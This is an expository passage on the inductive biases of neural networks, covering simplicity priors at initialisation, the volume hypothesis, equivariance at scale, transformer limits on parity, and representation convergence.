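Here θ stands for all the weights, p(θ) is the distribution from which they are drawn at initialisation, and N(θ) is the function the network computes with those weights. The bracketed term equals 1 when that function is f and 0 otherwise.

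The shares are unequal even for the single neuron described earlier, which can compute 14 of the 16 functions of two yes-or-no inputs. If its two weights and its threshold are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, "always yes" and "always no" each have a probability of about 28 per cent. The probability is 4.8 per cent for "copy the first input" and 1.5 per cent for "yes only if both inputs are yes". An equal split would give each function about 7 per cent.

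Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), measured the prior for networks with seven yes-or-no inputs. The inputs have 2^7 = 128 combinations, and a function gives a yes-or-no answer for each, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. The main network had ten layers of 40 units each and could compute all of them. Every function is therefore in the prior's support, and the prior can favour one over another only by giving it more probability.

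They drew the network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded the resulting functions. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing even one of them twice would be less than 1 in 10^22. In practice some functions came up again and again. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis, describes the pattern as Zipf's law, which also roughly describes word frequencies: a function's probability is inversely proportional to its rank. For seven inputs the law gives

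P(f) = 1 / (128 × ln 2 × rank of f)

so the most common function has a probability of about 1.1 per cent. The million most common functions together have about 16 per cent, although they are only about 3 in 10^33 of all the functions.

### How probability falls with complexity

The functions at the top of the ranking are simple ones. A 2018 paper on the parameter-function map had already proposed a bound that relates the two quantities:

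P(f) ≤ 2^(−a × K(f) + b), approximately

K(f) is the complexity of the function f, and a and b are constants that do not depend on f. When a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have. The bound prevents complex functions from being common but does not guarantee that simple ones are.

Ideally K would be Kolmogorov complexity, but no program can compute that in general, so Mingard and colleagues used a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, the idea behind zip files. They wrote out the function's 128 answers in a fixed order, and the method scanned the list for stretches that repeat earlier ones. "Always no" is a run of 128 zeros and "copy the first input" is 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, so both score low. A list made by tossing coins scores high because it has little repetition. Mingard and colleagues report that other complexity measures give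 similar results.

One of these measures comes from logic. Any yes-or-no function can be written as a list of conditions joined by "or", such as "A and B, or C and not D", and its complexity is the length of the shortest such list. Mingard proved that a simplified type of network corresponds exactly to such lists, and that its prior exponentially favours the short ones. For images, where nobody can list a function's answers to all possible inputs, Mingard and colleagues measured complexity by estimating how densely a network's decision boundaries, the places where a small change to the image changes the answer, are packed around the data.

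### When a strong bias is still too weak

A network can favour simple functions enormously and still produce mostly complex ones, because complex functions are so much more numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−aK), their combined probability is proportional to

2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K)

When a = 1, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. When a = 0.9, functions of complexity 100 are together 2^8 = 256 times as likely as functions of complexity 20, though each simple function is still far more likely than each complex one.

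Mingard and colleagues varied this balance by drawing the initial weights from normal distributions with different standard deviations, σ_w. Their main networks used the tanh activation function, which squashes each unit's output into the range from −1 to 1. When σ_w is large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs get unrelated outputs. Physicists call this the chaotic regime, as opposed to the ordered regime, in which differences shrink.

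At σ_w = 1, all levels of complexity were about equally common among random networks, as the formula predicts for a = 1. At σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were so much more numerous that almost every random network computed one.

They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. They used a variant of stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small batch of examples, and stopped when the network made no mistakes on the training set. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance on the test inputs.

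For each target function, they repeated training from 1,000 random starting points. On simple targets, the σ_w = 1 networks made far fewer test errors than the σ_w = 8 networks. The σ_w = 1 networks usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 networks usually learned a more complex one. The advantage shrank as the targets became more complex, and both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets. One would expect this from the no-free-lunch theorems.

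Another experiment gave each learner 100 training examples and limited the complexity of the functions it could return. All the learners did best when the limit equalled the target function's complexity. Raising the limit further made the random learner steadily worse, because it had more wrong functions to choose from. The σ_w = 1 network's performance hardly changed, because it rarely found complex functions even when the limit allowed them. So the prior prevented much of the overfitting that statisticians traditionally prevent by restricting the hypothesis class.

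### Predicting what training will find

A large σ_w could separately cause the weaker bias and the worse test results, since large initial weights change where training starts and can make training harder. Mingard and colleagues therefore checked whether the prior alone could predict which functions trained networks would find.

If training succeeds completely, only functions that fit every training example survive, and they keep the relative probabilities they had in the prior. Whether a function survives depends on its error rate. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m randomly chosen examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on 5 of the 128 inputs has about an 8 per cent chance of surviving, and one that is wrong on 32 has about one in 100 million. Grouping functions by complexity gives the prediction

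P(K | data) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m

P(K) is the combined prior probability of all functions of complexity K, estimated from random networks. The other factor depends only on the target and is averaged over the five most accurate functions at each complexity. Neither factor uses information about gradient descent.

The predictions closely matched the spread of complexities that training produced, for three target functions, several sizes of training set and both kinds of network. Using one function or fifty at each level instead of five made little difference. An earlier comparison by some of the same researchers found that random sampling and gradient descent produce a given function with similar probability across many data sets and architectures, so the failures at σ_w = 8 were probably not just a training problem. The evidence is strongest for small networks, though, and the formula predicts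 only how complex the learned function will be, not which function it will be.

The same framework turns the prior's fit to the data into an approximate limit on test error. Let P(S) be the probability that a random network gets every example in training set S right. Leaving out small correction terms, Mingard and colleagues give the relation P(S) ≤ e^(−mε), which means that

ε ≤ ln(1 / P(S)) / m

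If a random network has a 1 in 2^10 chance of fitting 64 training examples, the error is at most about 11 per cent. Under a uniform prior, the chance is 1 in 2^64 and the upper limit on the error is 69 per cent, which is worse than guessing. A bias towards simplicity lowers this limit only by making the actual training data more probable.

Experiments on images showed the same pattern. Mingard and colleagues trained standard networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and on 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. Increasing σ_w or the number of layers pushes a network further into the chaotic regime, and both changes increased the test error. When they replaced a quarter or half of the digits' training labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank. They could not calculate the likelihoods for systems of this size,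 so the image results resemble those from the small case but do not test the formula again.

### Which components create the bias

The effect of σ_w, which sets the spread of the initial weights, depends heavily on the activation function. In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, changing σ_w barely affected networks that used ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This is probably because doubling every weight in a ReLU network without constant terms multiplies the output by a fixed positive number, so a yes-or-no answer based on the output's sign stays the same. In a tanh network, doubling the weights pushes the units towards their extreme values and makes the function more jagged.

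In 2024, Damien Teney and colleagues examined the components of untrained networks one at a time. They computed the networks' outputs on evenly spaced inputs and measured complexity with Fourier analysis, which splits a function into slow and fast waves. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) summarises their finding that the bias towards simple functions comes from the architecture, above all from the activation function. The weights in layer normalisation, a component that rescales the values inside a layer, can strengthen or weaken this bias. The bias therefore depends on design choices, and a network made of other components could have a prior that favours complex functions.

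In 2025 Teney and colleagues asked which strength of bias is best for which task. They used a search procedure to learn an activation function for each task instead of choosing one in advance. On image classification, ReLU was close to the best they found. On tabular data and some regression problems, where the network predicts a number, activation functions that favour more complex functions did better. Tabular data often contain abrupt changes, which are hard to learn with a prior that favours smooth functions. A person's eligibility for a benefit, for example, may change at a certain age or income. A strong bias can also lead a network to rely on a shortcut, which matters most when the training data are few or skewed.

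The best strength of simplicity bias varies even among image tasks. Chang and colleagues adjusted several versions of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, by smoothing its activation functions or rescaling its normalisation weights. They measured how strongly the model's output responded to coarse and fine detail in an image. In one version, the strongest smoothing barely changed the response to coarse detail, from 3.28 to 3.22, but cut the response to fine detail from 2.06 to 1.33. Models with this stronger simplicity bias did better on images from unfamiliar settings, while models with a weaker bias better resisted adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes made to an image to cause a mistake. These are correlations in trained models, and the adjustments may have altered more than the simplicity bias.

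### Gradient descent or sheer volume?

An untrained network's prior matters for the finished system only if training preserves it. Gradient descent follows a path from one starting point rather than sampling weights at random, and that path might lead to functions that generalise well even if those functions occupy little of the weight space.

One known effect of the path is spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn slow variations in a function before fast ones. In the limit of very wide networks, the mathematics is simple. The error splits into independent components, and the part of component i that remains after training time t is

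e^(−κ_i × t)

where κ_i is that component's learning rate. Slow waves usually have large rates. If one component has a rate of 1 and another has 0.01, then after 5 units of time less than 1 per cent of the first error remains, but 95 per cent of the second. Stopping at that point gives a smooth function. In this limit the architecture and the initial weights determine the rates, so spectral bias is not purely a product of gradient descent either.

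In 2022, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more space. If so, almost any search that reaches a perfect fit will find one of them, whatever path it takes. The cleanest test is to draw random weights, without gradient descent, until a network fits the data.

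This procedure, called guess and check, works tolerably when the target function is simple. If a random draw produces the target with probability 2^−20, the search will take about a million guesses on average, or fewer if another function fits first. This is roughly equivalent to choosing among a million functions. With 200 training examples, a standard bound for a choice of that size limits the error to about 8 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

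*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two earlier tests of the hypothesis that gave conflicting results. In 2024, Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein used guess and check and found that the networks it produced generalised worse than trained ones. But the method is so slow that they could use at most 32 training examples and two classes. A second group used simulation methods from physics and much more data, and found that a typical network that fit the training data perfectly did about as well as a trained one, or better.

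Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They studied image classifiers whose weights can only be +1 or −1, so the number of possible settings is finite, though even the smallest network had 2^75,958 of them. To estimate how many settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy, they used the Wang–Landau algorithm. It moves through the settings by flipping a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how common each combination is. It uses that estimate to favor rarer combinations, so that it visits all of them about equally often. The longest run took 645 hours.

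The table gives results for their basic network on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. Both have ten classes, so guessing would score 10 per cent. The random-sampling column gives the most common test accuracy among settings that fit the training data perfectly.

| Images | Training examples | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
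| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

Both sides were partly right. With 30 examples, gradient descent reaches unusual settings that generalise much better than the typical setting that fits the training data perfectly, but with 600, the typical perfect fit already generalises well and gradient descent adds less. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the two biases complement each other and that their relative importance depends on the amount of data.

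It is less clear that the gap would eventually close. Most of the narrowing happened between 30 and 300 examples. Between 300 and 600, the gap for stochastic gradient descent, which uses small batches, grew slightly in three of the six combinations of network and data set. These networks are also tiny by current standards and, unlike ordinary networks, do not have continuous weights.

Pakman and colleagues also doubt that volume is a basic explanation. Whether a weight setting generalises well depends on the test data, so saying that good solutions take up more space comes close to restating what needs explaining. By contrast, researchers can measure a network's bias towards simple functions before choosing any task. On this view, good solutions occupy a large volume because they are simple and the network's prior favours simple functions.

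Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes such volumes mathematically. In a neural network, different weights can often compensate for each other, which makes some functions much more likely to arise from random weights than a count of the weights would suggest. Suppose a network's output is w₁ × w₂ × x and the right output is always zero. The network is nearly right if either weight is near zero. If both weights are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the squared product is below 0.0001 in 5.6 per cent of cases. If both weights had to be near zero, with w₁² + w₂² below the same limit, the figure would be 0.008 per cent.

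The theory describes how fast the volume shrinks, as the permitted error falls, by a number λ, called the learning coefficient. Lower values mean more volume, and in that sense a simpler solution. With n examples, the posterior weight of a region of settings with average loss L is roughly proportional to

e^(−nL) × n^(−λ)

Suppose one region's loss is 0.01 higher than another's, but its λ is 5 lower. The simpler region has more weight until n reaches about 4,200, after which the more accurate one has more. The theory can therefore explain why a learner might switch from a simple solution to a complex one as data accumulate. But it describes Bayesian learners, and applying it to gradient descent requires also assuming that training behaves like sampling from the posterior.

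That assumption probably fails for the systems people use most. Mingard argues that training approximates Bayesian inference in wide networks and examines where this breaks down, which is when networks begin to learn new internal features from the data. Mingard and colleagues say that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds. They use the initial prior to explain why large networks generalise at all, not why one network does better than another.

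### Is simplicity the explanation?

A bias towards simple functions helps only if the right answers are simple. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue that they usually are. Almost all conceivable data sets have no pattern. For example, fewer than one in 100 million of the possible lists of 128 answers can be compressed to 100 bits or less. Real data sets are compressible far more often. Goldblum and colleagues found that networks designed for images could also compress data from seemingly unrelated fields, and that even untrained language models tend to produce sequences of low complexity. They think one kind of learner can handle so many problems because networks are biased towards simplicity and real-world data tends to be simple.

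Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, object that this explanation relies on the good reputation of the word "simple". Classical learning theory does justify one kind of simplicity. If a learner chooses from a sufficiently limited class of functions, its error on new data will probably be close to its training error, whatever process generates the data. But this guarantee depends on the size and flexibility of the class, so it also holds for a small class of only complicated functions.

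The theorem doesn't cover modern networks, because the class of functions they can learn isn't limited in this way. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard image dataset with random ones, and ordinary networks still learned to reproduce them almost perfectly. The same networks predicted well when trained on the real labels. Researchers therefore turned from the simplicity of the class to the simplicity of the individual function that training selects. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem showing that simple individual functions generalise better.

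The bound quoted earlier from Wilson is not such a theorem, because it gives a better guarantee to any function with a higher prior weight, whatever kind of function that is. It would give the same guarantee if the prior favoured a million functions that look like noise, provided one of them fitted the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that all bounds of this kind are tight only when the prior suits the problem, which is the assumption that needs support.

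The second objection is that a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, as it does for the universal prior. For example, the parity function outputs yes when an odd number of its seven inputs are yes. It can be described in one short sentence and computed by a very short program, but writing it as conditions joined by "or" takes 64 conditions, each mentioning all seven inputs. The simplified networks in Mingard's thesis have a simplicity bias, but it favours functions that are short in this second language, and the networks cannot learn functions that are long in it, such as parity.

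Lempel–Ziv complexity also depends on the order chosen for listing the 128 answers. Scrambling the input codes in a fixed way would make most simple targets patternless for the network, even though the facts behind the data would be the same.

In an earlier paper, Sterkenburg applied this objection to Mingard and colleagues. He writes that it is interesting that certain networks have a prior resembling one popular compression method, but that treating that prior as a stand-in for a universal standard of simplicity adds nothing.

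This criticism of the broader claim is sound, but the measurements are still informative. Mingard and colleagues used an existing compression method rather than a language invented afterwards to fit their networks, and it predicted which functions random networks would compute and which ones training would find. Weakening the measured bias also made generalisation worse on targets that scored as simple, and made little difference on those that scored as complex. The experiments therefore support the narrower explanation that these networks generalise when their prior gives enough weight to functions close to the target. Here "simple" is only a convenient label for the functions that standard networks favour.

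Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three possible explanations for why so many real problems suit this prior. One is that the world itself is simple, perhaps because its physical laws are, but they find this too sweeping to explain much. Another is that people make data simple when they decide what to measure, how to sort it and which cases to include. That seems plausible for a curated collection of labelled photographs, but less so for text gathered from the internet, which nobody arranged for the purpose.

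The last answer replaces a general explanation with a separate one for each field. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that photographs of the real world have very specific statistical regularities. For example, the strength of their patterns changes with scale according to a power law, and deep networks are well suited to finding this kind of structure. Teney and colleagues' results favour this local approach, since ReLU's bias was nearly ideal for images but too strong for many tabular datasets. Another practical advantage is that engineers can test the approach before relying on a network in a new field. They can train versions with stronger and weaker biases on that field's data and compare their errors.

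## Whether more data makes architecture matter less

Engineers can choose a network's architecture to match what they know about a problem. Many researchers expect this choice to matter less as data and computing power grow. This has largely happened for accuracy on photographs. In molecular modelling, however, one study found that the advantage of built-in structure grows with scale, and a model without that structure can still fail badly on inputs unlike its training data.

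The claim that data can replace built-in structure can mean that models with different architectures reach the same final accuracy, that they need the same amount of data to reach it, or that they behave alike on unfamiliar inputs. Evidence for one of these does not establish the others.

### Assumptions built into a network

A convolutional network treats a pattern the same way in every position, and it also assumes that nearby pixels belong together. Both assumptions reduce the number of weights needed. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, a layer that computes 64 features at every pixel needs the following number of weights, leaving out constant terms.

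| What each feature depends on | Weights |
|---|---|
| Every colour value in the photograph | 483 billion |
| A 3 × 3 patch, with separate weights at each position | 87 million |
| A 3 × 3 patch, with the same weights at every position | 1,728 |

Limiting each feature to a small patch leaves about one in 5,600 of the weights. Sharing weights across positions divides the remainder by 50,176, the number of pixels, leaving 1,728. Each photograph then provides 50,176 examples for the same weights, although overlapping patches are not independent. But the layer cannot represent a rule that applies only in one corner of the picture.

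Mathematicians call such a layer equivariant to shifts, because shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. In general, a function f is equivariant to a transformation g if

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

A function f is invariant to a transformation g if applying g to the input leaves the output unchanged, so that f(g · x) = f(x). When a molecule rotates, for example, its energy stays the same, while the forces on its atoms rotate with it. Engineers can design layers so that these relationships hold for any weights.

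A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and updates an internal state by the same rule at every step. This assumes that the rule does not change over time and that a state of fixed size can hold everything worth remembering. Attention assumes less. For each element i, it computes a score s_ij for every element j, and then takes a weighted average of values v_j computed from the elements:

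output_i = Σ_j a_ij × v_j,  with a_ij = e^(s_ij) / Σ_k e^(s_ik)

Attention can weight distant elements as heavily as near ones. It also ignores order, so a transformer, which relies mainly on attention, needs position information if order matters.

### Photographs

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied an almost unmodified transformer to images. They cut each picture into square patches and treated the patches like words in a sentence. A 224 × 224 pixel picture gives 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. At the start of training, the network has no information about which patches are next to each other, so it has to learn this.

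Dosovitskiy and colleagues first trained their vision transformers on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs. The models scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size, and the "Large" model did worse than the smaller "Base" model. The Large and Base models were about equal with 14 million images, and the larger models showed their full advantage only with 303 million. Trained on those 303 million, the best vision transformer classified 88.55 per cent of ImageNet's test pictures correctly, against 87.54 per cent for a large convolutional network trained on the same images, and used about a quarter as much computing time. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", though they noted that training schedules and optimisers also affect such comparisons.

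Convolutional networks later caught up. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) modernised their design and reported that they matched or beat similarly sized transformers of a popular type, even after training on a large dataset. For *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion images. Their best network reached 90.3 per cent on ImageNet after about 110,000 core-hours on Google's specialised chips, and 90.4 per cent with an adjustment to the last stage of training. They estimated that three published vision transformers, which scored between 90.2 and 90.45 per cent, would have needed between 120,000 and 280,000 core-hours on the same chips. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the transformers' scores came from other papers and the convolutional networks' design suited these chips. But the result still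 removes the main reason for thinking that convolution holds a network back when data are plentiful. *CoAtNet* (2021), a hybrid of the two designs, had already reached 90.88 per cent.

Smith and colleagues see their result as support for the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods using more computation eventually outperform AI systems with human understanding built in. Ebtekar and colleagues argue similarly from the history of computer vision, where networks with little built-in structure replaced hand-designed image features, and convolution has since largely given way to still weaker assumptions. The later comparisons support only part of this argument. With enough images, a network can do without the assumptions behind convolution, but a network that keeps them does about equally well. This makes sense if the assumptions are nearly true of photographs, because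 they would then exclude few useful functions.

### Symmetry at larger scale

Image models differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one assumption. Physics allows cleaner tests because the symmetries are known exactly. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared an ordinary transformer with one that is equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections. They simulated scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide, and trained each network to predict the objects' positions at one moment from their positions at two others. Training each network took between 10^16 and 10^19 arithmetic operations.

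For a training budget of C operations, they estimated the lowest achievable loss as

ordinary: 1.03 / C^0.268  equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236

Over the range Brehmer and colleagues tested, the equivariant model's loss was about half the ordinary transformer's. By the first formula, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its loss. Some of this lead may disappear in practice, because they counted operations in an idealised way, and two models with the same count could differ tenfold in real training time.

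If extrapolated, the two curves would meet at about 10^27 operations, a hundred million times the largest budget in the study. But the exponents are uncertain enough that the lead could stay constant or grow.

A second experiment held computation fixed and varied the number of distinct training examples. With fewer examples, the ordinary transformer fell much further behind the equivariant one. Data augmentation, which here randomly rotated, shifted and reflected the examples on each pass through the data, could make up for this. After thousands of passes through a small dataset with augmentation, the ordinary transformer did as well as the equivariant one. Augmentation made no difference when the network saw each example only once.

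Someone who augments the data must already know that rotated scenes obey the same physics, and is adding that assumption through the examples instead of the architecture. Augmentation therefore doesn't show that data can replace knowledge of the symmetry.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found a larger effect in a study of molecules, *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*. They trained four types of network on up to 34 million examples to predict molecules' energies and the forces on their atoms. For each type, the loss fell roughly in proportion to C^(−γ), but the exponent γ depended on how the network handled rotation. The last column follows from the exponents.

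| Network | How it handles rotation | γ | Increase in computation needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | No built-in symmetry | 0.142 | 130-fold |
| EGNN | Uses vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 55-fold |
| GemNet-OC | Uses distances and angles, which rotation does not change | 0.255 | 15-fold |
| eSEN | Uses more detailed geometric quantities that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | 6-fold |

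With exponents this different, the gap widens as computation grows. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tested substitutes for built-in symmetry. They added a penalty for errors on five rotated copies of each molecule, which made training take six times as much computation and left the exponent unchanged. When they trained on 1 per cent of the data for 100 passes, augmentation kept the unconstrained network from overfitting, but the network's exponent was still 0.14 and eSEN's lead kept growing.

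The networks in the table differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC, for instance, processes groups of four atoms at a time. A comparison within one design is therefore more convincing. eSEN's exponent improved when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh gave it more detailed geometric quantities. But they limited their models to what fits on a single 40-gigabyte processor and left out ordinary transformers because training them was unstable. They also tried only one simple penalty. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) instead encourages equivariance in a transformer's internal features and reports that an ordinary transformer can then handle this kind of task.

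In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary transformer with a billion parameters on 4 million molecules. They compared it with a 6-million-parameter eSEN model trained on the same molecules with a similar amount of computation. The transformer's average energy error was 9 per cent lower, but its average force error was 41 per cent higher. It ran faster because current hardware suits transformers well.

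The researchers then examined what the model had learned. Its attention weights fell with the distance between atoms, and much of the drop came at 6 to 12 ångströms, about where designers of specialised networks usually set a cutoff by hand. When the researchers rotated a molecule, the predicted forces rotated almost exactly with it. But they had trained the model on randomly rotated molecules, so they had again supplied part of this symmetry.

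Their result is also consistent with the differences in γ, because two curves with different slopes can be roughly equal at one budget and diverge at larger ones. Only a comparison over many budgets could show whether the billion-parameter transformer's performance remains comparable as the budget grows.

*Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, reports that in some recent results, models with built-in symmetry improved faster as data grew, while data augmentation sometimes gave better accuracy on small datasets. This runs against the common assumption that built-in structure helps most when data are scarce. The tutorial calls for more systematic side-by-side comparisons, which seems right, since existing studies differ on whether symmetry changes the rate of improvement or only gives an initial advantage.

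### Unfamiliar inputs

A model can match others on familiar inputs and still do much worse on unfamiliar ones. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, trained networks to predict how a scene changes after an action, using only orientations within a quarter-turn. The equivariant network's error was the same at every orientation. An ordinary network trained without augmentation had an error at its worst unfamiliar orientation that was 12.7 times its error on familiar ones in a two-dimensional test, and 17.2 times in a three-dimensional test.

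The equivariant result follows from a short proof. The error is the length of the difference between the prediction and the outcome. If the scene rotates by g, an equivariant network's prediction rotates by g as well, and rotation does not change lengths:

‖g · prediction − g · outcome‖ = ‖prediction − outcome‖

The proof guarantees that the error is the same at every orientation, but not that it is small. In the three-dimensional test it was 0.43, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. The ordinary network did at least as well on familiar orientations, so testing only on those would not have revealed the problem. Training the ordinary network on all orientations reduced its worst error to between 1.06 and 1.46 times its error on the familiar ones. The proof holds at any scale, but Wang ran these experiments on a laptop, and larger models might fail less severely.

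It does require the environment to have the symmetry. Gravity, for instance, makes up different from down. Brehmer and colleagues dealt with this by giving their networks the direction of gravity as an input, so that direction could rotate with the scene.

Ordinary transformers can sometimes extend a symmetry beyond the training data. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to recognise three-dimensional shapes from sets of points, using a limited number of transformed copies of each shape. It learned to ignore shifts, rotations and changes of size from few copies. It needed more copies for combinations of these, and it struggled with transformations that change angles, such as stretching a shape in one direction. When they trained it only on small shifts, rotations or changes of size and tested it on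 larger ones, it still recognised many of the shapes.

Part of the explanation is in the attention formula. The score between two points is a learned variation on their inner product, x_i · x_j, which depends only on the points' lengths and the angle between them, so rotating both points leaves it unchanged. If training makes the scores close to a plain inner product, the attention weights stay the same under every rotation, including angles that never appeared in training. Stretching changes inner products, so a transformer has no equally easy way to learn that symmetry. So even a transformer without built-in geometry learns some symmetries more readily than others.

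Large image models also learn symmetries imperfectly. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) measured equivariance in 410 of these models and found that more data, larger models and better training improved it much more than one architectural change designed to improve it. But the models were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and the difference was greater for images unlike the training set, where users most need the symmetry to hold.

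### Limits that more data has not removed

Some functions remain hard for transformers even with plenty of data. The standard example is parity, which checks whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. Flipping any one symbol changes the answer. A function's average sensitivity is the number of symbols that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all possible strings. For strings of 101 symbols, it is 101 for parity, about 8 for a majority vote and 1 for copying the first symbol.

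Attention makes high sensitivity difficult because it averages. If all the scores lie between −B and B, the weight on any one of n symbols is at most

e^(2B) / n

With B = 2, this is 5.5 per cent for 1,000 symbols and 0.055 per cent for 100,000. In 2020 Michael Hahn proved that, under mild assumptions, a single symbol's influence on the output of a transformer with fixed weights shrinks in the same way, so on long strings the transformer cannot confidently tell an odd count from an even one.

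Parity is still within the support of a transformer's prior. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak designed a small transformer by hand that computes it for strings of any length. But in 2024, Hahn and Mark Rofin proved that solutions for highly sensitive functions such as parity become more fragile as strings get longer, so that tiny changes to the weights ruin them. Random initialization and gradient descent are both unlikely to find such a solution, so parity on long strings has very low prior probability.

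A related problem is length generalisation, or handling inputs longer than any in training. Even if a network is trained on every string of up to 40 symbols, its answers for strings of 41 depend on which rule its architecture and training favour. A recurrent network can solve parity at any length with one bit of memory that it flips at every 1. Grégoire Delétang and colleagues reported in 2022 that recurrent networks trained on short strings still computed parity on much longer ones, while transformers did little better than chance.

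The way a transformer represents position can be another obstacle. If the model learns a separate list of numbers for each position and no training input has more than 400 symbols, the list for position 500 keeps its random initial values, and more inputs of the same lengths would not change them.

Transformers do extend many other rules to longer inputs. In 2024 Xinting Huang and colleagues developed a theory to predict which ones, based on whether a simple programming language for counting and comparing can express the rule. The language can express majority voting but not parity. The theory's predictions largely matched experiments.

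These limits apply to a transformer that answers immediately. If it writes out a running answer after each symbol, each step depends only on the previous answer and the next symbol, so sensitivity no longer grows with the string's length, though the model still has to keep its place in a long string. A language model with access to a computer can also write a short program that counts the 1s. Changing how the model computes the answer therefore helps in a way that more examples of the original task do not.

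### Do different models converge on the same representations?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues suggested that architecture might matter less because networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. A network represents an item as a list of numbers that it computes internally. According to the group's Platonic representation hypothesis, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) summarises it, these representations become more similar as networks get larger, even between networks for images and networks for text.

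Researchers compare relations between items rather than comparing the lists directly, because the fifth number in one network has no particular connection to the fifth in another. One method gives both networks the same items, finds the ten nearest neighbours of each item in each network, and measures how many of those neighbours the networks share. With 1,000 items, two unrelated networks would share about 1 per cent of neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap between image and language models rose with the models' ability, but only to about 16 per cent.

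Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all pairs of items:

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

Here K_ij is the similarity of items i and j in one network and L_ij is their similarity in the other, after an adjustment for averages. A score of 1 means the two sets of similarities are proportional.

Such a score can be high even for unrelated networks. Suppose each of two networks assigns every item an unrelated random list of p numbers. In both networks, each item then resembles itself much more than any other item, and this alone raises the score. For n items, CKA is about p / (p + n). With 1,000 items, that is 0.09 for lists of 100 numbers and 0.91 for lists of 10,000. Larger networks usually have longer lists, so their scores can rise without any convergence. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), drawing on *Revisiting the Platonic Representation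 Hypothesis*, makes the related criticism that some of the apparent agreement may come from the additional chance correlations that larger models allow.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) tested language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Networks with random weights had more similar representations than trained ones, so a high similarity score does not by itself show that training made the models' representations similar. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and shared patterns in the training text.

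Other results suggest that some of the convergence is real. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that more capable models increasingly agree on how items relate to each other, both among close neighbours and across the whole collection. The agreement weakens under stricter measures that also compare distances. Two models might both place "cat" nearer to "dog" than to "car" but disagree about how much nearer. *Representing Beauty* (2025) cites an experiment in which Jha and colleagues translated between different models' representations without any matched pairs of items. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, since random representations would have no common structure to translate.

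Even so, similar representations do not guarantee similar answers. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, the models were most alike in the layers that process the input, before those that produce the answer, and on hard problems where their reasoning failed. Their similarity also does not show that architecture has stopped mattering, because they were all transformers trained on similar text. A more informative test would check whether networks of different designs, trained on separate data, form similar representations and make the same predictions on inputs that none of them had seen.

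## Training data as a prior

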